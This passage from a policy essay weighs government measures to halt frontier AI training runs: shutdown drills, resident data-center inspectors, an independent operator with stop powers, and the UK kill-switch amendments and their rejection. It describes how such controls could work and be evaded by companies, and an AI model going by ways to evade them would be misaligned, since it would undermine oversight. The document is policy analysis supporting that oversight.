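The drill takes 8 of the year's 8,760 hours, or less than 0.1%. It loses almost no training work because the developer saves a checkpoint first. Chatbot users would notice an outage, so the site could run the drill in one hall at a time, which would also strain the grid less.

A more basic problem is that a developer that shuts down successfully in a drill might still refuse a real order. Officials would learn more from an exercise in which outside technicians followed the plan without help from the developer's engineers. If the technicians could find the right racks and shut them down safely, a refusal would matter much less, though the plan would have to be updated whenever the developer moved its jobs.

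### Inspectors on site

Barnett recommends considering resident inspectors modeled on the NRC's, whose offices are at the plants they inspect. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for monitoring technology that isn't ready yet, and Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to continuous government monitoring of data centers. Keeping two inspectors on duty at all hours takes 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine people working 40 hours each. Employing them would cost very little compared with the $35.8 billion that Colossus 2 has cost.

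Inspectors with a view-only account could see which jobs were running and where. They could confirm that a run had stopped, and they would have the list of machines that officials need for a selective power cut. If they also had the powers of a mine inspector, they could order a run to stop.

Peach Bottom shows the risk of relying on inspectors, though. The NRC had resident inspectors there, yet it learned from a tip that operators were sleeping, and it found that this had gone on for at least five months. Mine owners have also deceived inspectors. At the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, guards radioed people underground to warn them when inspectors arrived. An explosion killed 29 miners there in April 2010, although inspectors had ordered people out of parts of the mine dozens of times in 2009.

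Governments should presumably treat inspectors as one source among several. The NRC could act within a week of the tip because it already had authority over the plant and employed staff who knew it. An inspector at an AI data center would likewise be the obvious person for a worried engineer to approach, and could check the engineer's story against the job register that afternoon. Developers may also fear that inspectors will leak their methods, but inspectors don't need a copy of the weights or the code to know which machines are training which model.

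### An operator that doesn't work for the developer

A more ambitious remedy would create the missing intermediary by law. The developer would keep its building and chips, but a separate company would have administrative control that the developer could not revoke. If that company obeyed government orders, the developer-run cluster in the thought experiment would score about as well as the managed cloud.

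The electricity industry already separates ownership from control in this way. PJM and ERCOT direct the flow of power over lines that other companies own. Federal regulators encouraged such arrangements in the 1990s, partly because a utility that controlled its own lines could favor its own power plants. Heim and colleagues, writing about cloud companies, similarly note that many industries restrict what the owner of a platform may do on it.

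Adding an operator would create a security risk, because each extra person with high-level access is someone a foreign government can bribe or hack. The operator would also have access to several developers' clusters, so an attacker who broke into it alone might stop every large training run in the country or, worse, steal the models.

Limiting the operator's powers would reduce the danger of theft. The operator needs to be able to stop machines and isolate them from the network, but not to read what is on them. The developer could encrypt the weights and keep the keys, as a bare-metal customer can. The law could also require two people at the operator to approve each stop. A malicious stop would still be possible, but training runs recover well from interruptions. A false stop would do more harm to a service that hospitals or businesses use, so the operator's power might cover only the machines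 used for training.

The operator's independence would also depend on who paid it. A company that the developer hires and can fire has a reason to be slow to act against the developer. The regulator could instead choose the operator and fund it with a fee on all large developers. Even then, the operator would need engineers who understood the cluster, and most of them would probably come from the industry.

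### Last-resort powers in the British Parliament

The most direct remedy proposed is a power to switch off data centers in an emergency. In 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding one to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with support from Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the power as a way to close data centers hosting AI that critically threatens infrastructure or national security.

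The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) could give a government minister the power to order the shutdown of a data center or of an AI system it hosts. Data center operators would have to install any equipment needed to comply, maintain a secure line to the government and hold regular exercises. If an operator broke those rules, the minister could have officials close the premises or turn off the systems. The operator could then ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation. The minister would have to explain any shutdown order to Parliament within seven days.

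The proposal handles an operator's refusal better than most, because it prepares for officials to act without the operator's help. It applies equally to clouds and developer-run sites. But the emergency has to involve an AI system that is already available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services, and that has contributed to a security or operational failure. Sites used for training would have to install the equipment and hold the exercises, but a dangerous model still in training wouldn't trigger the power.

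In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected the idea in September. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", Lloyd (2026) reports in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*. It reasoned that blocking a model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has warned about AI risks, found the decision understandable because one country's switch wouldn't work without the cooperation of the AI providers, according to Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne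 inteligence* (2026).

That objection is strong for a finished model with copies in many countries but much weaker for a training run, which happens at particular sites and produces nothing for users elsewhere until someone releases the model. The British government could do little about a run in Tennessee, but the same law in the United States would cover the largest sites discussed here. Barnett would still say that lasting restraint has to be international, because a rival country could train a similar model.

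The British government has instead proposed amendments, listed in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), that would let ministers order certain important organizations to disable or remove another company's products on national security grounds. Ministers could order a hospital system to stop using a particular AI service, for example. The power is poorly suited to a developer-run training site, because the risk has to come from something another company provides, and the developer provides its own model.

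*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government added a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms, wherever they are. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment of October 19 as a way to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow. Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026) records that the House of Commons was voting on the Lords' changes to the bill on November 24. So ministers have favored powers to find out what AI companies are doing over powers to switch off their data centers.

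In the United States, military reliance would be a harder objection to answer, given the Pentagon's argument that xAI must be able to keep improving Grok. The delay from an emergency shutdown would do the most harm in a war, when pressure to take risks with a new model would also be greatest. A law could require the armed forces to keep working copies of any model they depend on at separate sites, so that they could still use it if a training run were stopped. The next version of Grok would still be delayed, however. Officials would have to decide whether an improved model was worth the danger of training it, and Barnett expects such decisions to get harder as governments and the public come to depend more on AI.
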